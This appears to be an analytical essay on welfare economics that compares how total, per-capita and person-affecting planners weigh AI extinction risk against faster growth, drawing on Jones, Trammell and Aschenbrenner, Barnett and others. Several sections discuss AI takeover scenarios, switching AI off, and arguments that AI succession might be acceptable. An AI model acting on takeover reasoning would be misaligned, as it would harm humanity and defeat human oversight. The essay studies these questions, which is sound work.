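The choice of measure changes the decision only if the risk lies between the two cutoffs. On the benchmark figures, with the population growing by 1% a year forever, the cutoffs are 3.5% and 4.9% at γ = 2, and 36% and 50% with logarithmic utility.

Few of the estimates that Growiec and Prettner collect fall in either range. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the philosopher Toby Ord puts it at about 10%. At 3%, both planners go ahead whether utility is logarithmic or γ is 2. At 10%, both go ahead if utility is logarithmic and refuse if γ is 2. The estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, below 0.01%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, above 95%, are even further from the ranges where the measure matters. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of about 50% is an exception, because it is right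 at the total planner's cutoff for logarithmic utility.

The comparison is rough because these forecasts cover decades rather than a single risk at deployment. Still, for most of them, a planner would learn more from knowing γ than from knowing whether to use total or per-capita welfare.

### When the planner can wait

A cutoff assumes that the choice is to use AI now or never. Jones points out that it may be better to wait until safety research has lowered the risk, and to apply the cutoff only once the risk can't be reduced further.

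Waiting a year means 2% growth that year instead of 10%, which leaves people poorer in every later year than they would have been. Suppose the risk today is 3%, which is low enough for both planners to deploy the AI if they cannot wait. They would rather wait a year if that lowers the risk by more than the amounts below.

| Curvature (γ) | Per-capita welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 percentage points | 0.48 |
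| 2 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The total planner is more willing to wait than the per-capita planner in both cases. With logarithmic utility, the total planner would accept a 50% risk of extinction if the only alternative were never to have AI, because giving up AI for ever would be an enormous loss. But a year's delay reduces the value of the future with AI by only 0.5% for this planner, compared with 0.7% for the per-capita planner. A high cutoff is therefore a poor argument for deploying AI quickly if a delay would make it safer.

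## A risk of extinction that continues each year

If AI brings a constant yearly extinction hazard h instead of a single risk at deployment, the planner has to weigh decades of faster growth against a growing chance that humanity has died out. For now, we assume that there is no extinction risk without AI and that nobody can switch the AI off once it is running.

### The highest hazard a planner would accept

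A continuing hazard works like extra time preference, so the planner discounts the future with AI at r + h and the safe future at r. With logarithmic utility, the safe future is worth U₀ = v/r + g₀/r². The highest acceptable hazard, h*, makes the two futures equal:

v/(r + h*) + g_A/(r + h*)² = U₀.

Solving this quadratic gives

r + h* = [v + √(v² + 4 × g_A × U₀)] / (2U₀).

With the benchmark figures, U₀ is 350 for the per-capita planner, and the formula gives r + h* = 2.75%. Subtracting r = 2% leaves a maximum acceptable hazard of 0.75% a year. The total planner has a U₀ of 800 and an r of 1%, and accepts a hazard of at most 0.55% a year. When γ = 2, the equation becomes 7/(r + h*) − 1/(r + h* + g_A) = U₀.

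| Curvature and measure | Highest acceptable hazard | Chance of extinction within a century |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, per-capita | 0.75% a year | 53% |
| γ = 1, total | 0.55% | 43% |
| γ = 2, per-capita | 0.10% | 10% |
| γ = 2, total | 0.036% | 3.5% |

The total planner is more cautious in both cases, even with the logarithmic utility that made this planner bolder in a single gamble.

The timing of the risk can change the decision. For example, the Metaculus estimate of a 3% risk by 2100 equals a hazard of 0.041% a year if spread evenly over 74 years. At γ = 2, both planners would accept a single 3% risk. If the 0.041% hazard continued forever, the per-capita planner would still use the AI, but the total planner would refuse.

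### Early gains and late losses

Suppose the hazard is 0.65% a year and utility is logarithmic. The next table shows each person's utility without AI, and their utility with AI multiplied by the probability that humanity is still alive.

| Year | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.5 | 7.2 | +0.7 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 7.9 | +0.9 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 8.4 | +0.4 |
| 150 | 9.0 | 7.9 | −1.1 |
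| 200 | 10.0 | 7.1 | −2.9 |
| 300 | 12.0 | 5.1 | −6.9 |

AI raises expected utility for about 115 years and lowers it in every year after that. The per-capita planner gives the early years enough weight to accept AI, with welfare of 369 units compared with 350 without it. The total planner gives more weight to the later years and rejects AI, since welfare would be 731 units with it and 800 without it.

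For any curvature of 1 or more, the gains come before the losses, so a lower discount rate always reduces the acceptable hazard. With logarithmic utility and an r of 0.1%, the planner would accept a one-off risk of 75% but a continuing hazard of only 0.11% a year. AI adds 8% to consumption in its first year, and a year of life is worth six years' consumption, so even the most impatient planner would refuse a hazard above 8%/6, or 1.33% a year.

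### If people can switch the AI off

A planner who can stop using AI, and be safe afterward, will accept a higher hazard. With logarithmic utility, one more year of AI makes consumption about 8% higher in every later year, which is worth (g_A − g₀)/r. It also brings a chance h of losing a future worth v/r + g₀/r². The planner stops when the gain and the expected loss are equal, at

v(c*) = (g_A − g₀)/h − g₀/r.

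At a hazard of 0.65%, the per-capita planner uses AI for 53 years and the total planner for 43. If all growth came from AI, the last term would be zero and both planners would stop using AI at the same time, as in Jones's model where all the growth arrives at once.

At γ = 2, the option of switching the AI off raises the highest acceptable hazard from 0.10% to 0.62% for the per-capita planner, and from 0.036% to 0.40% for the total planner. Here, the option changes the acceptable hazard more than the choice between per-capita and total welfare does. Growiec and Prettner doubt that people would have this option, because they expect an AI takeover to be irreversible.

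### Extinction on a known date

Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to kill everyone, but only after T years. They calculate how large T must be for the planner to prefer this to safe growth of 1.75% a year forever.

The table gives the answers when growth with AI is 20%. With time preference of 3% and population growth of 2%, the 3% columns again apply to the per-capita planner and the 1% columns to the total planner. The starting values imply a very high value of life when γ is above 1, so the last two columns repeat the calculation with v = 6.

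| Curvature (γ) | Published, r = 3% | Published, r = 1% | With v = 6, r = 3% | With v = 6, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 years | 104 years | 41 years | 86 years |
| 1.5 | 200 | 619 | 67 | 220 |
| 2 | 382 | 1,191 | 88 | 310 |

Suppose extinction is due in 80 years and utility is logarithmic. On Growiec and Prettner's assumptions, the per-capita planner gets about 480 units of welfare with AI and 378 without it, so accepts AI. The total planner gets 975 with AI and 1,251 without it, so rejects it. The two planners would still disagree if v were 6.

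Faster growth makes an earlier date acceptable, but the effect is much smaller when utility has higher curvature. At a discount rate of 3%, raising growth with AI from 5% to 40% brings the published date forward from 92 years to 37 with logarithmic utility, but only from 228 to 194 at γ = 1.5.

When extinction is possible rather than certain, delaying it also changes which planner accepts more risk. In Growiec and Prettner's results for logarithmic utility and 20% growth, a 50-year delay raises the acceptable probability of extinction from 35% to 99% at a discount rate of 3%, but only from 59% to 74% at 1%. With that delay, the more patient planner, who discounts at 1%, accepts less risk than the other. On the benchmark figures, the order reverses at a delay of about 41 years.

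The result is similar when the annual risk of extinction rises with consumption toward a ceiling. With logarithmic utility and 20% growth, the highest acceptable ceiling is 1.2% a year at a discount rate of 3% and 0.78% at 1%. With a utility curvature of 1.5, the corresponding ceilings are 0.008% and 0.002%.

### If going without AI is also dangerous

So far the planner could always avoid the risk of extinction by giving up AI. Growiec and Prettner note that a small background hazard, unrelated to AI, would not change their results qualitatively. That is reasonable if the hazard is the same with and without AI. For example, at γ = 2, a hazard of 0.1% a year in both futures only raises the one-off cutoffs from 4.9% to 5.0% for the per-capita planner and from 3.5% to 3.7% for the total planner.

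But AI might remove the hazard, perhaps by helping to prevent pandemics or nuclear war. Suppose deploying AI carries a one-off risk, after which humanity is safe, while a future without AI has a continuing hazard. The cutoffs are then much higher:

| Yearly hazard without AI | γ = 1, per-capita | γ = 1, total | γ = 2, per-capita | γ = 2, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 50% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
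| 0.1% | 40% | 56% | 9.6% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 51% | 69% | 25% | 37% |
| 1% | 60% | 78% | 38% | 53% |

At γ = 2, an extinction risk of just 0.03% a year without AI is enough to make the total planner accept more risk from AI than the per-capita planner does. The dangers of going without AI fall mostly in later years, to which the total planner gives more weight.

The figures are based on the assumption that AI removes every other danger at once. A less optimistic version needs a theory of how technology creates and removes risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner provide.

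### How faster growth can lower the risk

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster development can reduce the danger from existing technology by bringing technical solutions sooner and making people rich enough to pay for more safety.

In the 2024 version, state risk depends on the level of technology, A. If δ(A) is the yearly hazard at that level, cumulative risk is

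X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA,

and the chance of long-run survival is e^(−X). The second integral adds up the risk over levels of technology instead of years. Faster growth means fewer years at each level, and so less risk.

For example, suppose the hazard is 0.5% a year until technology has improved about 7.4-fold, and zero after that. At 2% growth this takes 100 years, and humanity has a 61% chance of surviving. At 10% it takes 20 years, and the chance is 90%. If technology stops improving before then, the hazard never ends and extinction is eventually certain.

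This works only if the yearly risk of extinction eventually falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. Otherwise, humanity eventually dies out even with a temporary acceleration.

Wealth provides a reason to expect the hazard to fall. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner decides each year what share of potential consumption, x, to consume, and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard is

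δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ sets its overall level, α is how strongly technology raises it, and β is how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. A poor society consumes everything, so the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, they eventually spend enough on safety to bring the hazard down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

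Their simulation uses a γ of 1.5, 2% growth and a current hazard of 0.1% a year. The hazard starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Eventually, the hazard falls by 0.4% a year while consumption grows by 0.8%, because much of the growth in output goes to safety. A ten-year jump in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

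Curvature matters here for a different reason than in the single gamble. Survival is possible only if γ is above 1. Otherwise, the planner never gives up consumption fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite, so eventual extinction is certain.

### Transition risk and the safest growth rate

Transition risk comes from developing new technology, so the risk in a given year depends on how fast technology changes. Suppose there are ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%, whether they take place over one year or ten. Only cancelling some of the experiments lowers that total. Speed affects the total if experiments are more dangerous when they happen together, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from the early ones.

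A model with both kinds of risk can have a safest growth rate. Suppose again that technology has to improve 7.4-fold to reach safety, which takes 2/g years. State risk is 0.1% a year, and transition risk is 0.5 × g² a year, so doubling the speed quadruples it. Cumulative risk is

X = (2/g) × (0.001 + 0.5g²) = 0.002/g + g.

| Growth rate | Chance of extinction before reaching safety |
|---|---|
| 1% | 19% |
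| 2% | 11% |
| 4.5% | 9% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 19% |

With these illustrative figures, the safest growth rate is about 4.5%. Up to that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, so the planner faces a trade-off only above it, where faster growth makes people richer but less safe. Growth rates of 2% and 10% are equally dangerous in this example, so a planner choosing between them would choose 10%.

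Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate is typically positive and could easily be high. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". If all the risk is transition risk, stopping completely is safest.

Safety spending can also weaken the link between speed and transition risk. Some measures, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, protect against many experiments at once, so they cost less per experiment when development is fast. According to the 2024 version, this doesn't apply to measures each laboratory has to pay for separately, such as safety equipment.

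### Why a heavier weight on future people can favor speed

Faster development may raise the hazard now and lower it later. Suppose humanity can reach safety slowly, with a hazard of 0.2% a year for 100 years, or quickly, with a hazard of 0.6% a year for 20 years. To isolate the effect of risk, suppose that utility stays constant and speed has no other benefit. The value of each path is in years of present welfare:

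| | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching safety | 82% | 89% |
| Value under per-capita welfare | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| Value under total welfare | 88.4 | 89.7 |

The per-capita planner prefers the slow path, which is safer for the first few decades. The total planner prefers the fast path because more people will live after those decades, and humanity is more likely to survive to that point. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in their slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

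Their planner can be read as using total welfare. A footnote in the 2024 version gives two interpretations of the discount rate, ρ. Either the population is fixed, or it grows at rate n and the planner maximizes total welfare with a rate of time preference that exceeds ρ by n. ρ is therefore the effective discount rate, r. The simulation sets ρ to 2%, so with population growth of 1% it describes a total planner whose time preference is 3%. A per-capita planner with the same time preference would need ρ to be 3%.

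A lower rate also leads the planner to spend more on safety. At the simulation's curvature, cutting r from 2% to 1% eventually doubles the value of the future. At any given level of technology, the planner then consumes 24% less and faces a 43% lower hazard. A total planner may therefore want both faster technological progress and stricter regulation of how people use technology.

### When slowing down is safer

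Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument applies to speeding up technology as a whole, but AI could advance much faster than the means of controlling it. In one of their examples, danger grows with technology while safety improves only with time, so speeding up technology can turn a good chance of survival into certain extinction. They also say their results are not a case against regulating dangerous technologies. 2PM goes too far in treating their paper as a general argument against slowing down.

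The argument that wealth brings safety is also open to doubt. According to *Summary*, an online digest of one of Thorstad's papers, he objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft made consumption the source of the danger, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this problem because technology now raises the hazard. But the model still assumes that a society can always lower the hazard by spending the gains from new technology on safety. Trammell himself told Epoch AI in an interview that new goods could make people less willing to give up consumption for safety as they get richer. For example, someone who could buy a much longer and healthier life might value an extra dollar more than people do today.

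The case for slowing AI is strongest if safety research can use the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of operating a model from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Slowing down without doing more safety research exposes people to existing models for longer and leaves the danger of each advance unchanged. A lab can instead put all its computing power into safety research, then follow its original development path later. Computing power keeps growing during the delay, so the delayed development takes a smaller share of it and leaves more for safety research.

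In Gan's scenario, developing AI at full speed over 18 months carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Delaying for safety research cuts this to 8%, even if the research is only just productive enough for the lab to keep the monthly hazard below a set limit and finish no more than a year late. The delay deprives customers of 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures are based on forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

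## When AI changes the number of people

In the calculations so far, the population grew at the same rate with and without AI, so each planner discounted both futures at the same rate. AI could change population growth by curing diseases, by making children easier to raise, or by creating digital minds that count as people. A planner who uses total welfare then needs two discount rates:

r without AI = ρ − n₀, and r with AI = ρ − n_A,

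where n₀ and n_A are the population growth rates in the two futures. A planner who uses per-capita welfare still discounts both at ρ.

### Halving the death rate

Suppose births and deaths each equal 1% of the population every year, so the population is constant, and time preference is 2%. Jones uses equivalent figures in a version of his one-off gamble where AI also halves the death rate, to 0.5%. If the birth rate stays at 1%, the population grows by 0.5% a year, and the total planner discounts the future with AI at 1.5% instead of 2%.

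With a γ of 2, the future is worth 7/r − 1/(r + g), as before. Per person now alive, that gives:

| | Total welfare | Per-capita welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 325 | 325 |
| With AI, death rate unchanged | 341.7 | 341.7 |
| With AI, death rate halved | 458.0 | 341.7 |

If AI doesn't affect deaths, both planners have a cutoff of 4.9%. If AI halves deaths, the total planner's cutoff rises to 1 − 325/458, or 29%, which is Jones's published figure. The per-capita planner's cutoff stays at 4.9%, because the average utility of the people alive each year doesn't change.

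Almost all of the jump comes from the larger population. If AI halved deaths but left growth at 2%, the total planner would still accept a 26% risk. Extra consumption soon stops adding much to utility, but under total welfare, a second person with a utility of 6 adds as much as the first, so higher curvature makes little difference here. At γ = 3, halving deaths raises Jones's cutoff from 1.9% to 26.5%.

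Jones explains the result by saying that mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". In later slides, he adds that each person dies from either cancer or A.I., and that only the total risk matters. That is true for an individual but not for society, because births can replace people who die of ordinary causes, but nobody is born after extinction. Avoiding a death is worth so much in Jones's model because he holds the birth rate constant, so each survivor adds to the population and, through later births, to all future generations.

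Inferring time preference from market returns removes this disagreement when population growth is the same in both futures, but not when AI changes that growth. If the population is constant today, both planners infer the same ρ from the same return. They then disagree only about how to value the population growth that AI would bring.

### More births, or fewer

The total planner's calculation uses only the difference between the birth rate and the death rate. An AI that raised the birth rate to 1.5% and left the death rate at 1% would also justify a 29% risk, although nobody would live any longer.

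harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, objects that an AI able to double lifespans could surely change birth rates too, and replaces births and deaths with a single rate of population growth. The next table does the same for the benchmark, with a constant population if there is no AI.

| Population growth with AI | Total planner's cutoff, γ = 1 | Total planner's cutoff, γ = 2 |
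|---|---|---|
| −0.5% | 12.5% | Refuses even a safe AI |
| 0% | 36% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 59% | 29% |
| 1% | 78% | 53% |
| 1.5% | 93% | 77% |
| 2% or more | Any risk short of certainty | Any risk short of certainty |

The per-capita planner's cutoffs are 36% and 4.9% in every row. At γ = 2, each extra 0.1 percentage points of population growth raises the risk the total planner accepts by almost five percentage points.

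The first row is more surprising. AI might lower birth rates, for example if people came to prefer the company of AI to raising a family. At γ = 2, the total planner would reject a perfectly safe AI that raised consumption growth to 10% if it also made the population shrink by slightly more than 0.1% a year. With logarithmic utility, the threshold is about 0.75% a year. If birth rates are already falling for other reasons, only the part of the decline that AI causes counts against AI.

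Population growth also changes the rule for when to switch the AI off in Jones's first model, where all the growth and danger arrive at once. If each year of use also raises the population by a rate n, the planner stops when

v(c*) = g/(h − νn).

A planner who maximizes total welfare subtracts the population growth that AI brings from the extinction risk. With 10% economic growth, a 1% risk for each year of use and a γ of 2, the per-capita planner uses the AI for 4.5 years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. If each year of use also adds 0.5% to the population, the total planner uses it for 11 years and accepts a 10% chance. If each year adds 1% or more, the total planner never switches the AI off.

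harsimony finds such risks suicidal and tries giving extra people less weight as the population grows. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2%, the acceptable risk is 52% under total welfare, 36% when the value of a population rises with its logarithm, and 8% when it levels off faster still.

The logarithmic figure, however, depends on the units used to count population. harsimony sets today's population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, on the grounds that adding a constant to utility makes no difference. It does make a difference when extinction has a fixed value of zero. If the planner instead counts people one by one, today's population of 8.2 billion has a logarithm of about 22.8, and extra growth hardly matters. On the benchmark figures, with constant utility, population growth of 0.5% would then justify a risk of about 1%, compared with 25% under total welfare.

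### When the discount rate is close to zero

Jones also asks what happens if the planner puts more weight on the distant future. He lowers the difference between the rate of time preference and the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%. With a birth rate of 1%, this means a time preference of 0.55%. He also assumes that AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

Without AI, the discount rate is 0.55%. Halving the death rate lowers it to 0.05% for the total planner. At γ = 2, the future is worth about 1,230 without AI and 7/0.0005 = 14,000 with it, so the cutoff is 91%. Jones gets similar cutoffs at other values of γ. The per-capita planner discounts both futures at 0.55% and has a cutoff of only 3.1%.

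One planner would therefore readily accept an AI with a 50% chance of killing everyone, while the other would firmly reject it. But the 91% figure depends on the population continuing to grow for an extremely long time. At a discount rate of 0.05%, half the value of the future with AI comes more than 1,386 years from now. By then the population would be more than 8 trillion, over 1,000 times today's.

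Jones recognizes that a constant birth rate makes the population grow forever, and gives a second example to show that this growth doesn't matter. Suppose the same number of people are born every year, each lives for a fixed number of years with constant utility, and the planner doesn't discount. The number of people alive equals yearly births times life expectancy. Doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200 therefore doubles the steady-state population, and a total planner would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it.

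The example shows that large risks can be acceptable without endless population growth, but the difference between 50% and 91% matters. If the number of births stays constant in the low-discount case, the population levels off at twice today's size and the cutoff falls from 91% to 34%.

Even a 50% cutoff allows near-certain extinction if such gambles come up repeatedly. A planner who took ten in a row, each with a 50% risk, would have less than a 0.1% chance of avoiding extinction.

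### Longer lives or more people?

A per-capita planner would give up nothing for an AI that let everyone live twice as long. This seems odd, because the planner is ignoring the same preferences it uses to measure the harm of extinction. These models base the value of a year of life on what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. A person with 2% time preference and a γ of 2, whose consumption grows by 2% a year, would give up two thirds of her consumption in every future year to halve her death rate.

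Longer lives don't in themselves raise total or average welfare. Suppose a village always has 100 people. Either one person is born each year and lives to 100, or two are born each year and live to 50. If everyone has a utility of 6 a year, the village's total is 600 a year and its average is 6 in both cases. But a whole life is worth 600 in the first case and 300 in the second, before discounting.

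A per-capita planner could instead average lifetime utility over everyone born in the same year, as Grill proposes, and add up the averages. To apply this to the benchmark, suppose the number of births stays constant and AI halves the death rate. The population after t years is then 2 − e^(−0.005t) times today's, and the future is worth

∫ e^(−0.02t) × (2 − e^(−0.005t)) × (7 − e^(−0.1t)) dt = 411.

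The total planner's cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/411, or 21%. The planner who averages whole lives has the same cutoff, because every generation is the same size and dividing by a constant doesn't change the cutoff. If births rise, the averaging planner's cutoff stays at 21%, because a generation's average doesn't depend on its size.

| Measure at γ = 2 | Deaths halved, same birth rate | Deaths halved, same number of births | Birth rate raised to 1.5%, deaths unchanged |
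|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 29% | 21% | 29% |
| Per-capita, yearly average | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Per-capita, lifetime average | 21% | 21% | 4.9% |

Only the lifetime average separates the benefit of longer lives from the benefit of having more people. This makes it the fairer interpretation of per-capita welfare when AI changes death rates, at least if the measure should reflect how well the average person's life goes. The yearly average is also defensible, because the same amount of life takes place in both village cases, and a planner might see no reason to prefer dividing it among fewer people.

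Jones himself moved to lifetime utility in a later version of his model. He gives the planner one discount rate for comparing generations and each individual another for her own future. If utility is constant and AI changes only the death rate, the cutoff is

1 − (i + m_A)/(i + m₀),

where i is the rate at which people discount their own future, and m₀ and m_A are the death rates without and with AI. With an i of 1%, Jones gets 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%. An i of 2% would give 17%, and an i of zero would give 50%, as in the steady-state example.

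The planner's own discount rate no longer affects the cutoff, because it determines how much later generations count and every generation gains by the same proportion. In Jones's 2025 slides, a planner with a γ of 3 would accept a risk of about 25% to halve mortality, even if the social discount rate fell to zero. The cutoffs above 90% therefore come from population growth, and disappear when AI only lengthens lives.

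Even 25% is probably too high for an AI that halves death rates. In Jones's model, the chance of dying is the same at every age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Real death rates roughly double with every eight years of adult age, so halving them at every age would delay death by only about eight years. Doubling life expectancy would require AI to slow aging. In the steady-state example, a rise in life expectancy from 80 to 88 would justify a risk of 9% instead of 50%.

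### If AI systems count as people

Medicine and higher birth rates could raise population growth by a percentage point or two. Digital minds could raise it far more. Growiec and Prettner point out that software can be copied perfectly at no cost and run on all the available hardware, and they expect computing power to keep growing by 20% to 30% a year. They value only human welfare, so in their model this growth matters only for what people can consume. If each running copy of an AI counted as a person, the population would grow as fast as computing power.

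With 2% time preference and 20% population growth, the total planner's discount rate is −18%, and the value of the future is infinite. It would be finite only with a population weight below 0.1. Physical limits would presumably end such growth, but the population could grow a great deal before then.

Suppose there are soon 80 million digital people, equal to 1% of humanity. Their number grows by 20% a year for 50 years, then stays level at about 220 times today's human population. If each has the same yearly utility as a human, their future is worth about 4,500 years of humanity's present welfare, compared with 50 years for a constant human population. Even if there were only a 1% chance that digital people had any welfare, their expected value would be 45 years, almost as much as humanity's.

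These figures require a way to count digital minds. If a data center runs a thousand identical copies of a program, all doing the same thing, it is unclear whether they count as a thousand people or one. A mind that runs ten times as fast as a human brain might also live through ten years of experience in one year. How these questions are settled could change the total planner's answer by a factor of a thousand.

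The per-capita planner can ignore the number of digital minds only if they are exactly as well off as humans. Suppose 8 billion people, each with a utility of 7, share the world with 8 billion AIs. If the AIs each have a utility of 4, they lower the average from 7 to 5.5, and the per-capita planner would rather not create them, even if their lives are good and people lose nothing. If they each have a utility of 10, the average is 8.5, and it would rise to 10 if all the humans died, although total welfare would fall by 41%. A per-capita planner who counts AIs may therefore be more willing than a total planner to see humans replaced.

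Digital minds also break the assumption that human extinction ends all welfare. If AIs with good lives survive, extinction no longer scores zero, and the cutoff becomes

(welfare with successful AI − welfare without AI) / (welfare with successful AI − welfare after human extinction).

With the benchmark's constant population and a γ of 2, the future with AI scores 341.7 if humans survive, and the future without AI scores 325. If a world of AIs without humans were worth half as much as the future without AI, the cutoff for extinction risk would rise from 4.9% to 9.3%.

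### Does utilitarian reasoning support delay?

The researcher Matthew Barnett uses this possibility to criticize the usual longtermist argument for delaying AI. The argument is that extinction would destroy nearly all future value, while faster progress would only bring the benefits slightly sooner, so even a small reduction in extinction risk is worth a long delay, and that delay gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk.

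Barnett accepts that the first step works for an asteroid, which would leave no civilization behind. But if AIs took over, they could build their own civilization, with enormous numbers of minds. A utilitarian who counts all welfare equally needs a reason to think the AIs' future would be worse than a human one. Barnett argues that supporters of delay rarely give such a reason, and that many are really relying on a preference for the human species.

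Barnett doesn't deny that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed. But if the argument rests on people alive today, it must also count those who would die because of a delay. About 63 million people die each year, and Barnett expects the number to rise. He estimates that if AI could have prevented all of these deaths, a ten-year pause would lead to about 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population. Cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% would save only 1% of the population in expectation. Nick Bostrom works through the question in more detail in a 2026 paper about people already alive.

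One reply is that Barnett puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because human lives plainly have value, while nobody knows whether AIs will be conscious. Barnett answers that an AI civilization could also turn out to be far better than ours, and that a utilitarian should suspend judgment.

Suspending judgment doesn't help much with the decision, though. If AIs have only some chance of being conscious, their future has to be much better than ours when they are conscious to make up for the cases where it is worthless. A planner who doesn't discount also needs only a small difference between the two futures to justify delay. Suppose the future would last a billion years, and AI rule would on average be 0.1% worse than human rule. Cutting the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point would then be worth 10,000 years of the future, far more than the loss from a year's delay. If AI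 rule would instead be 0.1% better on average, a takeover would be preferable by the same calculation. The case for delay therefore depends on which future is better in expectation, and Barnett is right that there is little evidence about that.

Barnett's argument is stronger in the economic models because they discount later benefits. With a constant population, a γ of 2 and a 3% extinction risk, both planners would wait a year if it lowered the risk by at least 0.14 percentage points, assuming a world without humans is worth nothing. If that world is worth half as much as a future with successful AI, the delay has to lower the risk by 0.33 points. If it is worth nine tenths as much, the required reduction is 1.9 points, and if it is worth the same, no reduction would justify waiting.

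Other critics say they value humanity's future more than AIs' future because the next generation of humans will share far more of their values. Barnett replies that this is a preference for one's own species. That is a possible moral view, but anyone who gives this answer concedes his main point, that the case for delay isn't purely utilitarian. Supporters of delay can also dispute his figures. If each year of delay cut the extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points, it would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it, even if, as he assumes, AI would otherwise prevent every death.

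### The case against letting utilitarians decide

*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers (September 2026), largely agrees with Barnett about what utilitarianism implies but treats those implications as a reason to reject the theory. If AIs could produce more well-being than humans from the same resources, total utilitarianism would recommend giving them everything. Philosophers call such a being a "utility monster". The essay warns that a large share of people in AI development lean toward total utilitarianism, and that some might risk human extinction to make a vast population of happy AIs possible.

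The main philosophical example in AI Frontiers is a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, which describes a compromise where such AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. AI Frontiers replies that a utilitarian forced to choose between the two would still choose the AIs. This is right if the only goal is to maximize total welfare. If humans account for 0.01% of the future's value, the planner would let them die out to raise the chance of achieving the other 99.99% by slightly more than 0.01 percentage points.

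But total utilitarianism also gives reasons for caution that the essay hardly discusses. Replacing humans with AIs that turned out to feel nothing, or to suffer, would be an irreversible disaster by utilitarian standards. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AIs have good lives and a 50% chance that they have no experiences. Handing over the future now would yield half of its potential value on average. Waiting a century to find out would lose only 1% of that value at a discount rate of 0.01% a year, though it would lose 86% at 2%. The longtermists the AI Frontiers essay is most concerned about usually have very low discount rates, so they have the strongest reason to wait.

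The evidence that utilitarians in AI companies threaten humanity is also thin. The essay relies heavily on friendships, marriages and links to the effective altruism movement, and concedes that none of the people it names may support extinction. It also cites an estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior. That would be alarming if true, but the estimate comes from only one researcher, Andrew Critch.

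As an alternative, AI Frontiers proposes "Eigenism", a theory in which people care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. This would protect humans by giving less weight to digital minds with little connection to them, but it would also reduce the weight on distant human descendants. For example, if connection halved with every 30-year generation, the yearly discount rate would rise by about 2.3 percentage points. With 2% time preference and a constant population, the loss from extinction would fall from 50 years of present welfare to 23.

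The essay criticizes total utilitarianism and sets aside the average version. Switching to per-capita welfare wouldn't protect humans, because replacing them with happier AIs would raise the average. Growiec and Prettner avoid the problem by leaving AIs out of the welfare function. Whose utility the planner counts can matter far more than whether the planner adds it up or averages it.

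## Counting only people who are already alive

Total and per-capita welfare both give weight to people who don't exist yet. A third option counts only the people alive today. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view because, in its simplest form, it holds that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for a particular person. Extinction is then bad because it kills people, and the absence of later generations adds nothing to the harm.

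Per-capita welfare includes the years after everyone now alive has died. Suppose everyone became infertile but otherwise lived a normal, happy life. A planner who counts only existing people would see no loss, while a per-capita planner would count the loss of every year after the last death.

Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, with a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. With 2% time preference, a planner who counts only these people discounts the future at 4.5% a year. The loss from extinction is then 1/0.045, or about 22 years of present welfare, compared with 50 years under per-capita welfare and 100 under total welfare.

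If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% but doesn't change how long people live, the planner who counts only existing people accepts a one-off extinction risk of up to 5.7% at γ = 2, close to the per-capita cutoff of 4.9%. With logarithmic utility, the cutoff is 22%, compared with 36% under per-capita welfare, because existing people won't live to enjoy most of the growth.

### What existing people would pay for safety

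In his 2025 study of safety spending, Jones takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He starts with people who care only about their own lives. They give up some consumption each year for a decade and then face a single risk of extinction. It is optimal for them to spend until the utility lost by giving up another dollar of consumption equals the expected utility gained from a better chance of surviving.

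Jones's baseline risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. A full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If people spend a share s of GDP each year for ten years, the remaining risk is therefore

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10s).

He values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption. He cuts this by a quarter because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives, and discounts at 1% a year. With a γ of 2, the best share is 15.8% of GDP a year.

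To include future generations, Jones adds the number of future people multiplied by the value of each one's life. He counts as many future people as there are people today, and values each life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, since a newborn has a whole life ahead. He calls this modest altruism, but it is close to what a total or per-capita planner would choose if the population were constant. At a 1% discount rate, the whole future is worth 100 years of present welfare. People now alive will live through 29 of those years, so future people's share is 2.5 times theirs.

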